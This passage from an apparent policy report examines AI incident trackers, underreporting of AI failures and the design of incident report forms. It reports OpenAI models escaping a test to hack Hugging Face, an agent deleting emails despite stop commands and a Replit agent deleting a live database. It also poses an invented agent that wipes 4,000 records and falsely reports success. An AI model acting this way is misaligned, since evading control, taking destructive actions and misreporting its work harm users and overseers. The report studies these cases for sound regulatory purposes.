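| OECD monitor | A group of articles about actual or possible harm | Language models | About 18,935 in mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | An incident or a broader issue | Human reviewers | 1,420 in September 2024 |
| MIT tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database | A language model | 1,600 |

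### Why their counts differ

In spring 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had 14,530 entries, about ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460. Definitions explain part of the gap. More than a third of the OECD's entries were hazards, a category that can include almost any worrying news about AI. In November, the hazards on its front page included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components and a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs. The AI Incident Database normally excludes forecasts and general risks.

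Late articles also inflate the OECD's count. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. One entry, dated 10 November 2026, covers the news that Australia would create an AI regulator because an OpenAI agent had breached a government health website in June. The monitor classified this news as an incident, but under the AI Incident Database's rules the new regulator would be a response to the June incident.

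Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect of such differences on counts of cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching OECD entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The much smaller AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. Six were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests and general warnings. A language model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 people or conversations, almost all of them from two of the general entries. The estimate for 2024 was two. Because a single entry can represent one death or tens of thousands of conversations, the number of entries doesn't measure the amount of harm.

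The trackers also use different sources. The OECD monitor takes only news articles, but its front page in November had stories from Serbia, Türkiye, South Korea and Bulgaria. The AI Incident Database also accepts court filings, academic papers and social media posts, but its media reports are almost exclusively in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A discrimination case known only from an American lawsuit could therefore appear only in the AI Incident Database, and a scam known only from a Serbian newspaper could appear only in the OECD monitor.

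### One breach in three entries

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a good test of the trackers because both companies published detailed accounts of it. The AI Incident Database has an entry on it, *Incident 1604*. The OECD monitor has two entries that mention it, from 21 July and 27 August.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD, 21 July | OECD, 27 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the summary | Human editor | Language model | Language model |
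| System blamed | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex in "Persistent Mode" |
| Date of the breach | 11 July, inferred | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Classification | Incident | Incident | Hazard |
| Later developments | Added up to 25 September | None in the summary | None in the summary |

The two OECD entries describe the same breach, but the second, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*, confuses it with a separate story about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Wired reported on 27 August that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex would keep working until someone told it to stop, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). That mode did not cause the breach, which OpenAI attributed to an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

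The mistake probably came from articles that discussed both stories. TIC's en la Web's *OpenAI quiere un Codex que no para nunca* (2026), for example, mentioned the July breach and noted that OpenAI had called the model responsible "highly persistent". A language model summarising such articles could easily have treated the persistent model and the persistent mode as the same thing.

The August entry also contradicts itself. Its title and summary describe a breach that disrupted Hugging Face's operations, but the explanation of its classification states that no harm has occurred, possibly because the OECD uses different models to summarize and classify entries. Similarly, the summary of a November entry about cybercrime in Hyderabad describes significant financial fraud, while the explanation states that no actual harm has occurred. A researcher who selected incidents by label would miss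 both cases, and one who searched for "Hugging Face" could count two breaches.

The summary in the July entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, is much better. It correctly states that OpenAI's models escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face to cheat. But it states that no customer data was stolen. OpenAI later reported that the agents had copied private code repositories and rows from a private dataset, so that statement was at least incomplete. The OECD generates each summary when it adds the entry, so early mistakes are likely to remain.

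The OECD labelled the July entry an incident on the grounds that the breach disrupted critical infrastructure, though that term fits a platform for sharing AI models only loosely. The AI Act requires companies to report such disruption only if it is serious and irreversible, so the OECD's labels are a poor basis for estimating how many incidents companies had to report under the Act.

The AI Incident Database's entry is the most useful of the three. It links to 12 sources, including both companies' accounts, and its editor added later findings, including that the agents created nearly one million shortened links for the attack. The entry's date, 11 July, falls within the period OpenAI gives for the compromise, although Hugging Face's timeline starts two days earlier.

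Even this entry has gaps. The field for harmed parties lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face, although one of the attached articles reports that the agent also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs. The editor's chronology starts in early July and leaves out the warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. The title uses "reportedly" for the breach, even though both companies had confirmed it and the guide tells editors to state admitted events directly. Researchers therefore cannot rely on that word to separate disputed cases from confirmed ones.

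### How reliable are the classifications?

Human experts often disagree about how serious an incident was. In a pilot study described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk level under the AI Act. With so little agreement on severity, a graph showing a rise in severe incidents could reflect the raters' habits.

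The study then compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the models did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

The models may do worse on new cases, because the researchers improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents on which they tested them. The comparison probably also favours the models, because the researchers compared each reviewer with another fallible reviewer, but compared the models with an answer that two people had already discussed and corrected. The initiative plans a larger study with separate test cases and intends to reclassify the whole database.

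People who classify incidents by hand rarely finish. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues drew on more than 750 incidents for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, but only 214 had been classified under a detailed scheme for harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody had applied any one scheme to the whole database as of July 2026. Entries can also lack basic facts. At least three of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 had no date.

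### Deepfakes, famous companies and one editor's interest in Kosovo

About half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A fake video of a politician is made to be seen by the public, so a journalist can write about it the same day. When a credit model rejects reliable borrowers, there is no comparable public evidence for a journalist to find.

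Editors' choices also affect which incidents a tracker records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 25 political influence operations among its 148 new incidents, and 14 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports about Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. The search preserved incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored, but it made comparisons between countries meaningless. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as measures of frequency.

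A rise in the number of incidents added to the database doesn't necessarily mean that AI failures became more frequent. The database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, a rise of 36%. But some of the 148 had happened years earlier, including one dated January 2020.

Well-known companies and the United States account for a large share of incidents in older counts. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that Tesla, Facebook and Google together were the users of the systems involved in about 16% of the AI Incident Database's cases. The United States accounts for 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents, and China for 5.9%. These companies also have enormous numbers of customers, so without figures on how widely AI systems are used, nobody can tell how much of this concentration is due to press attention.

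The number of articles attached to an incident is not a good measure of public attention either. *From Incidents to Insights* found that one prolific contributor often submits many of the articles on an incident.

### What trackers add to official reports

Trackers are public, while most European incident reports will not be. Anyone can download the complete AI Incident Database, read the sources and correct a classification. The OECD monitor is less convenient because its website limits downloads to 100 results at a time.

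Trackers can also include incidents that fall outside legal reporting rules. The AI Incident Database includes an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop, which would probably not be a serious incident under the AI Act. It also includes allegations that Eightfold's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants, but the Act's reporting duty will not cover hiring systems before December 2027. Official systems would also miss most deepfake scams, another large group, because the criminals will not report them and the company that made the software may never learn of them.

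This variety makes trackers useful for discovering what kinds of failure exist. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) used AIAAIC's privacy and ethics cases to develop a classification of incidents. A classification requires many different examples, but they do not have to be representative.

A tracker can't include an event that remains secret, so none could have recorded the early warnings at OpenAI until somebody made them public. It is also hard to establish causes from the news, because journalists seldom have the logs. The Hugging Face entry contains unusually good technical evidence only because the companies and outside researchers published it.

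Shares of incidents can mislead as easily as totals, as with robotaxi crashes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The share could have fallen even if such failures became more common, as long as reports of deepfakes grew faster.

Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate the rate of bad responses from the trackers alone, so they combined OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide and self-harm with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they rest on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's.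 But a researcher using only the trackers would have seen a steep rise in incidents and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

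## Why do failures go unreported, and can the missing share be estimated?

If AI resembles medicine, companies will report only a small share of the failures they should. Nobody appears to have measured that share for AI. A regulator could estimate it by comparing separate lists of the same kind of failure, but would need audits to find harm that nobody has noticed.

### Four steps from a failure to a report

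A failure enters the official data only if someone notices it, traces it to the AI system, judges that it meets the legal threshold and files a report. In this invented example, 1,000 events occur that the law requires companies to report.

| Step | Share that passes | Events left | Events left if people notice 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 60% | 600 | 900 |
| Someone traces it to the AI system | 50% | 300 | 450 |
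| The company judges that it meets the threshold | 40% | 120 | 180 |
| The company files a report | 70% | 84 | 126 |

The authority receives 84 reports and never hears of the other 916 events. If people start noticing 90% of events, perhaps because of better monitoring or newspaper coverage, it receives 126 reports, a 50% increase, even though the systems fail as often as before.

Companies knowingly withhold only some of the missing reports. If every company filed every report it considered necessary, the number of reports would rise from 84 to 120. If every company applied the threshold correctly, it would rise to 210. With these figures, clear rules would add more reports than strict enforcement.

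The reporting threshold is hard to apply because it requires both technical and legal expertise. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, reports that security analysts work with system logs and network traffic, while authorities want to know who was affected and how. It cites research showing that few teams have both the technical and the legal skills to decide whether an incident is reportable under NIS2. The founder of the AI Incident Database likewise expects an impasse over AI safety data unless companies better integrate their legal and engineering departments.

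Companies can also fail to detect an incident themselves. According to the same review, T-Mobile learned from outsiders about a 2021 breach that exposed the data of 77 million customers.

### Why AI failures are easy to miss

AI systems can do harm in small amounts spread over many decisions. For example, if a fault makes a hiring tool wrongly reject 1% of applicants, and 200 employers each use it on 50 applicants a year, it wrongly rejects 100 people a year. The average employer has only one such case every two years, so no employer has enough cases to see a pattern.

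The tool's provider could find the pattern by combining the employers' logs, but it may not have access to them if the tool runs on the employers' own servers. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE describes a similar problem for cloud companies in *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024) and argues that service providers should not have to report incidents in environments that only their customers control. Even with every log, the provider would not know which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

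Some harms have no clear moment at which anyone could report them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The accounts of these incidents all came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none came from a child.

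When people do notice harm, they may disagree about its cause. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty about the causes and extent of harm unavoidable in AI incident reporting. A company can use that uncertainty as an excuse, but it can also be sincerely unsure. For example, OpenAI and outside researchers disagreed about what OpenAI's agents had done at RubyGems. Companies' monitoring of their own AI agents also has gaps, so even developers miss some misbehaviour.

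### When does it pay a company to report?

A company that knows about a reportable failure can compare the cost of reporting it with the cost of keeping quiet. In purely financial terms, reporting pays when:

*chance of discovery × (penalty + lost trust) > cost of reporting*

A company that reports a failure faces compensation claims, bad publicity and an investigation that takes up staff time. If it keeps quiet and someone finds out, it would face a penalty and lose trust.

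The AI Act's maximum fines are large. Each is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A company uses AI in a way that the Act prohibits | €35 million or 7% |
| A provider of a general-purpose model breaks its duties, including incident reporting under Article 55 | €15 million or 3% |
| A deployer of a high-risk system breaks its duties, including the duty to tell the provider about a serious incident | €15 million or 3% |
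| A company gives a national authority false or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |

The fine for a provider that fails to report under Article 73 is less clear. Article 99 sets the fines for high-risk systems, but it does not list reporting under Article 73 among the duties that carry the €15 million fine. It does cover the provider's duty to run a quality management system, which must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. An authority could probably fine a provider that had no working reporting procedure, but the penalty for a single missed report may depend on national law.

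Even the largest fines do little to encourage reporting if discovery is unlikely. For example, a model developer with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million. Suppose that it would also lose €20 million in business if customers learned that it had hidden a failure, and that reporting would cost it €3 million. With a 1% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is €0.8 million, so hiding the failure is cheaper than reporting it. Doubling the fine increases the expected cost to only €1.4 million. With the original fine and a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is €4 million, and reporting becomes cheaper.

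Authorities also rarely have reason to impose the maximum fine. If the company expects a fine of €5 million, reporting saves it money only when the chance of discovery exceeds 12%.

People often fail to report without weighing the consequences. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health workers do not report the side effects of drugs. In 86% of the studies, workers did not know what to report or how, and in 85% they lacked time or interest, or forgot. Fear of a lawsuit was a factor in 29%. A technology company facing a €60 million fine has more reason to weigh the consequences than a nurse, but its engineers may still not know that an event is reportable.

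### How much goes unreported in other fields?

To measure underreporting, researchers need to find events without relying on the reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

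Serious harm is not always much better reported. In 19 of those studies, which looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share of cases that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases had reached the national system. But at one Australian centre, reports had been made for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Because reporting rates can differ this much even between similar kinds of harm, it is risky to apply one of them to AI.

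*1 in 3 FDA safety reports*, from Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a study of late reporting on medical devices. The study covered more than 4.4 million reports to the American device database between September 2019 and December 2022. Companies filed 13.6% of them after the 30-day deadline. More than two thirds of the late reports, roughly 400,000, were filed over six months after the company learned of the event. The study could not count reports that were never filed.

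*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) reports figures obtained from British regulators through freedom of information requests. Operators of essential services and digital companies reported 30 cybersecurity incidents in 2024 under a law based on the predecessor of NIS2. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, recorded 89 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to August 2024.

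The comparison suggests substantial underreporting, but it does not establish that two thirds of serious incidents went unreported. The periods differ by four months, and the agency also counts attacks on organisations that the law does not cover. Some of the 30 reports may concern incidents outside the 89, and five of them came from a single breach at a supplier. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* attributes many of the missing reports to organisations that never detected the attack, but Ali and Hicks say the cause is unclear.

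The evidence on data breaches is weaker still. The same review cites an analysis of eight American states with mandatory reporting, which found inconsistent patterns but apparently gave no overall rate. In finance, the European Supervisory Authorities suspect that banks underreported payment-related incidents under DORA.

The closest figure for AI comes from company filings to American investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 publicly known AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). In one case, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI.

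The result shows that companies rarely volunteer information about AI incidents, even when the press has already covered them. It is not an estimate of how many failures companies would hide from an AI regulator, because American securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and an accident can injure many people without affecting a huge company's value.

Underreporting also skews the mix of reports. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* notes that people report mild side effects far less often than serious ones, so deaths make up a much larger share of reports in drug databases than of actual side effects. Reports also increase when an adverse event is newly identified, which *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the "notoriety effect". After a well-publicised lawsuit over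 a chatbot, a regulator should expect more reports about chatbots even if the chatbots behave no worse than before.

### The same rules can produce too many reports

Ali and Hicks also found evidence of overreporting. The British health department received 54 reports from England in 2024, but only six met the legal threshold. The water regulator for England and Wales received 14, and five of those fell below it.

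An unclear reporting threshold can cause both overreporting and underreporting, because cautious organisations report minor events while others overlook serious ones. DIGITALEUROPE warned of overreporting under NIS2 and proposed that an incident should count as significant only if it meets at least two criteria. It also wanted the reporting period to start only when a company knows with "a reasonable degree of certainty" that the incident has crossed the threshold.

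Its members would save money under these proposals, but the British figures support the concern. Officials who spend time on 48 unnecessary reports have less for the other six. Still, requiring two criteria would also exclude events that did severe harm of only one kind. Keeping the minor reports and labelling them would be better for researchers, because those reports may be the only official record of near misses.

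### Estimating the missing failures from two lists

Two incomplete lists can reveal roughly how much both have missed. Suppose a regulator has 80 reports of a certain kind of failure, a tracker has 60 incidents of the same kind from the same period, and 12 appear on both lists. The regulator has 12 of the tracker's 60 incidents, or 20%. If it also has 20% of all incidents, the total is 80 / 0.2 = 400. The standard formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

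*80 × 60 / 12 = 400*

Together the lists contain 128 different incidents, so an estimated 272 are on neither.

Ecologists developed this method to count wild animals. They caught and marked some, then checked how many of the next catch were marked. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), which examines the method's use for counting victims of modern slavery, explains that the formula is nearly unbiased if the lists are independent. Independence means that an incident on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second.

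In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to drug-induced kidney injuries at a French university hospital. They searched the hospital's records for the first half of 2019 and found 445 cases. The national reporting database contained 36 cases from the same hospital and period, and 27 were on both lists. The estimated total was 445 × 36 / 27, or about 593, with a 95% confidence interval of 485 to 702. By that estimate, only 6.1% of cases had reached the database, although French law requires health professionals to report them.

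The reported cases were much more severe, with more than half in the most serious category, compared with 18% of the unreported ones. Doctors also reported only 3.0% of the injuries that began in the hospital, but 10.5% of those that began before the patient arrived. They may have been reluctant to report harm that their own hospital had caused. If so, AI companies might be reluctant to report their own failures too. But the injuries that began outside the hospital were also more severe, which could explain the difference.

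Famous incidents make the estimated total too low because they are likely to be on both lists. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, is in the AI Office's files and in two public trackers. Such cases inflate the overlap between the lists, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

Suppose there are 400 incidents, 20 of them so famous that both lists include them. The regulator's list also has 60 of the other 380, and the tracker has 40. By chance, about 6 of these will be on both lists, so the total overlap is about 26. The formula gives 80 × 60 / 26, or about 185, less than half the true number. If the researcher sets the famous cases aside, the formula gives 60 × 40 / 6 = 400 for the rest. Adding back the 20 famous cases gives 420, close to the true 400.

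Medicine has the same problem. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) gives the example of hepatitis A patients, who tend to go to hospital after a positive blood test and so appear in both laboratory and hospital records. Famous cases are hard to separate from the rest in practice, because fame is a matter of degree.

Errors in matching the lists usually push the estimate the other way. If the researcher fails to recognise 4 of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 400 to 600. This is a serious risk with AI trackers, which Mengesha and colleagues found can split one event into several entries. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged three trackers, they instructed their language model to keep records apart if it was unclear whether they described the same incident. That was sensible for a catalogue, because a wrong merger removes an incident, but every missed match inflates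 a two-list estimate.

A regulator could compare its own reports with customer complaints or insurance claims. Two trackers that both rely on the news would be a poor choice of lists, since a widely covered story will probably reach both. Ideally, the regulator should add a third list, because with only two it cannot tell whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three for this reason, but found only one study that had used three.

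Adding more lists does not help count failures that have no chance of appearing on any of them. If no applicant or employer notices that a hiring tool discriminates, the harm will be missing from the reports, the complaints and the news. The French researchers partly avoided this problem by searching medical records for signs of kidney injury, whether or not a doctor had blamed a drug.

An AI regulator could do something similar by checking a random sample of decisions. Suppose providers report 400 harmful errors among 10 million decisions, and auditors find 5 in a random sample of 10,000. The estimated total is 5,000, so providers reported about 8% of them. With only 5 errors found, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 1,600 to 11,700, and the reported share from 3% to 25%. A sample ten times as large would narrow that range considerably. Famous cases would not bias the result,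 because the auditors choose decisions at random.

### Which remedies would help?

Protection from penalties lowers the cost of reporting. If it cut that cost from €3 million to €1 million for the developer described earlier, reporting would be cheaper on average than staying silent once the chance of discovery exceeded about 1.3%, instead of 3.8%. NASA's system offers pilots such protection for honest mistakes and has received millions of reports.

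Opponents can object that immunity could let a company escape punishment for harm it should have prevented, and that a company counting on immunity has less reason to prevent the next failure. Supporters can reply that a fine deters little when discovery is unlikely, so the regulator gives up little by waiving it and gains information that could prevent later failures. The law can limit immunity to fines, so that victims can still claim compensation. It can also deny immunity to anyone who acted deliberately or recklessly.

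This reply is stronger for employees than for companies. An engineer who reports an honest mistake gains nothing by repeating it, but a company may keep earning money from a risky product. The law should probably protect individuals fully, reduce fines for companies that report promptly and completely, and keep the maximum fine for concealment. Article 99(7) of the AI Act takes a small step in that direction. It directs national authorities to consider whether the company reported the breach itself when setting a fine, but it does not promise a reduction.

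Confidential channels reduce the harm that publicity can do to those who report, and they can collect events that the compulsory rules leave out. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends voluntary reporting alongside compulsory reporting, and an easy way for the public to report incidents. A public channel would be useful when someone notices harm that no company has noticed.

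The studies of health workers suggest that protection from lawsuits and confidentiality would help only a minority of reporters. In studies that asked about lawsuits, an average of 20% of respondents said that fear of them affected their reporting. The figure was 13% for confidentiality and 37% for the lack of a reporting form. Training increased reporting, but the effect faded, so García-Abeijon and colleagues recommend repeating the training.

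Whistleblower rules raise the chance that a hidden failure is discovered. If each employee who knows about the failure has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 10% when 5 employees know and 64% when 50 know. A small increase in each employee's willingness to speak up can therefore make a failure that many employees know about very hard to hide.

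Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive bans retaliation against workers who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. If an employer dismisses such a worker, it must prove it had another reason. This protection has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether it increases reporting.

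The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, but a near miss may not be a breach. Many of the engineers who build the most capable models also work in the United States, where their protection depends on American law. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at the largest developers, but mainly when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 itself.

Audits also raise the chance that failures are discovered, and random audits would measure the share that goes unreported. The evidence for audits is indirect. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which AI providers reduced their systems' unequal error rates after an independent audit made them public. This shows that outside scrutiny can improve products, but not that it makes companies report more. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*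 (2025) quotes an editorial in which researchers conclude that the safety of medical devices depends on active surveillance of routine health data, with incident reports as a useful addition. The AI equivalent would be regular checks of logs, which would be expensive and need strict privacy rules.

Giving several parties a duty to report mainly helps more failures get noticed. If a provider and a deployer each independently notice half of all failures, together they notice 75%. The AI Act already gives duties to both. But a legal duty is not enough, as the French hospital's 6.1% shows. Each party may also assume that the other will report, and in 12 of the 65 studies of health workers, some respondents did not think reporting was their responsibility.

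Separate reports from providers and deployers would also give regulators two lists to compare. But the Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider at once, so the same incidents will tend to appear on both lists, and the estimated total number of incidents will be too low. To correct for this, a regulator could use the report form to ask each company whether it found the failure itself or heard about it from the other.

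## What should an AI incident report form ask for?

An AI incident report form should have separate questions for what the system did and why, because a company often learns within days what happened but may never learn why. The European Commission has published one template for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. Both have room to describe the event, but neither seems to ask how much the system was used or what tools it could operate.

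### Trade-offs in designing a schema

A schema is the set of fields, permitted values and definitions that a report must follow. Even a date needs a definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission asks for an incident's end date without defining when an incident ends. If a provider repairs a hiring tool in June and the wrongly rejected applicants get interviews in September, one company might enter June as the end date and another might enter September.

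Most forms need both free text and fixed categories. Free text can hold details that nobody expected when designing the form. Fixed categories are much easier to count, but they can fit new kinds of failure poorly, as DORA's causes do with AI agents. Categories are more useful if software can read them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the AI Vulnerability Database, a collection of weaknesses in AI systems, has machine-readable categories, while the detailed harm scheme made for the AI Incident Database has no formal version.

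Adding fields to the form gives researchers more information, but companies will leave more fields blank. Suppose companies fill in each optional field 80% of the time, independently of the others. A researcher who needs three of those fields can use 51% of the reports, and one who needs ten can use 11%. A few compulsory fields are therefore better than many optional ones.

A single form for all sectors allows comparisons between them, but it can't include questions specific to each one, such as questions about doors for a lift manufacturer or loans for a bank. Some schemas, such as the one in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, cover only one field. A reasonable compromise is a common core with a few extra questions for each sector. European aviation authorities similarly share one taxonomy for very different kinds of occurrence.

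Early reports can warn others while the danger continues, but they contain more guesses. Staged reporting, as under DORA and NIS2, is the usual compromise.

### What the two Commission templates and the OECD framework contain

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (September 2025) is a draft, and no final version seems to have followed. It was probably adapted from a form for physical products, since it asks for serial and batch numbers and in one place uses "manufacturer" where the AI Act uses "provider".

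The Commission's template for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission issued the template as PDF and Word files (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025), so someone may have to copy the answers into a database.

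Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of those 29 appeared in at least three of the four schemes, and the other 19 filled gaps.

The table compares the three. Its middle column follows act legal's list of what providers of general-purpose models must report.

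| Subject | High-risk template (draft) | General-purpose template | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Product name, model, software and firmware versions | Model involved | System name and version, optional |
| Use context | Intended purpose; whether a professional operated the system | No separate item | Industry, business function and task |
| Autonomy and tools | None | No separate item | Four levels of autonomy; nothing on tools |
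| Harm | Eight tick boxes; number of users affected | Description of the harm and the victims | Severity, type and amount of harm |
| Near misses | None | Only patterns connected to a serious incident | Yes, as "hazards" |
| Cause | Free text, preliminary and final | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Six categories with free text |
| Exposure | None | None | Breadth of deployment, from pilot project to widespread |
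| Log reference | None | Description of the available evidence | Supporting material, not specifically logs |
| Links to other reports | Authority's reference number; other authorities informed, and under which law | None | None |

The high-risk template is strongest on dates. It has fields for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it, when the company realised it was reportable and when it sent the report. Researchers could use these dates to help tell whether slow detection or slow legal decisions delayed a report.

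The template's question about "users affected" is a poor fit for the systems that many of the reports will cover. A hiring tool's users, for example, are recruiters, but its mistakes harm applicants. If a tool wrongly rejects 900 applicants at a firm with two recruiters, the firm could enter 2 or 900. The template also has no field for the underlying general-purpose model, so an authority might receive reports on five hiring tools without noticing that all five run on the same faulty model.

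The OECD's form covers the widest range of subjects, but only seven of its fields are compulsory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter, the supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. A complete report could therefore omit the date, the country and the name of the system. Making the name optional makes sense for members of the public, who may not know which system affected them, but a company reporting an incident with its own product can name it.

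The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the EU seeks to align with the OECD's framework. So far the template for high-risk systems includes neither the OECD's severity scale nor its questions on autonomy and causes, so a researcher would have to work out severity, autonomy and causes from the free text.

Nobody appears to have tested any of the three forms by giving the same incidents to several people and comparing their answers. In 2025 the OECD planned to test its framework by letting people submit incidents to its monitor, and it encouraged national authorities to try the framework.

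### What researchers have proposed

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out the components of a compulsory incident report. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the proposed report would cover near misses, include technical documents about the system, and state whether the harm can be repaired and how often it occurs. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that are unclear when a company reports. The components are based on experience in transport, health care and cybersecurity rather than on a trial with AI incidents.

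The template from Sidhu and colleagues deals with uncertainty more carefully. Reporters mark each date and count as known, estimated or unknown. They describe the system's observable behaviour in one field, without causal explanations, and suspected causes in another. They also count affected users and non-users separately, which would solve the problem with job applicants. The template is untested, and its designers call it a starting point.

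Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, applied their schema to 602 candidate cases involving AI agents from public sources, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record has a supporting quotation and fields for the agent's autonomy, its capabilities, what triggered the event and which safeguards were in place. If the source does not establish a fact, the record marks it as missing.

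The schema also separates harm that occurred from harm that somebody showed to be possible. Of the 285 records that come from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, only 5 involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. Without that distinction, an increase in security research could be mistaken for an increase in harm to customers.

Public sources often lacked the information for the most useful fields. Kumar and colleagues left tool privileges, financial losses and the performance of safeguards out of their main analysis because too few sources covered them. A regulator could require companies to supply this information. Near misses were also rare in the registry. Of the 92 failures without an attacker, only 5 did no real harm, probably because companies seldom publicise mistakes they catch in time.

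A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the registry has no measure of agreement between independent coders. Its schema is also of little use for most hiring and credit systems, because it excludes non-generative software that ranks people or decides who is eligible.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes a schema for analysing losses that insurers might cover. The schema lists the evidence available in public sources next to the evidence a claim would require. An incident form could also list missing evidence, so that investigators know what to request before a company deletes it. The schema has not yet been validated on real incidents.

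### A customer-service agent deletes 4,000 records

Suppose an online shop runs an AI agent that answers customers and can edit their orders. A customer asks it to remove an old delivery address. The agent deletes the order records of 4,000 customers, tells the customer it has removed the address, and marks the task as successful. An employee notices 40 minutes later and restores the records from a backup.

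In a similar case in the registry, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

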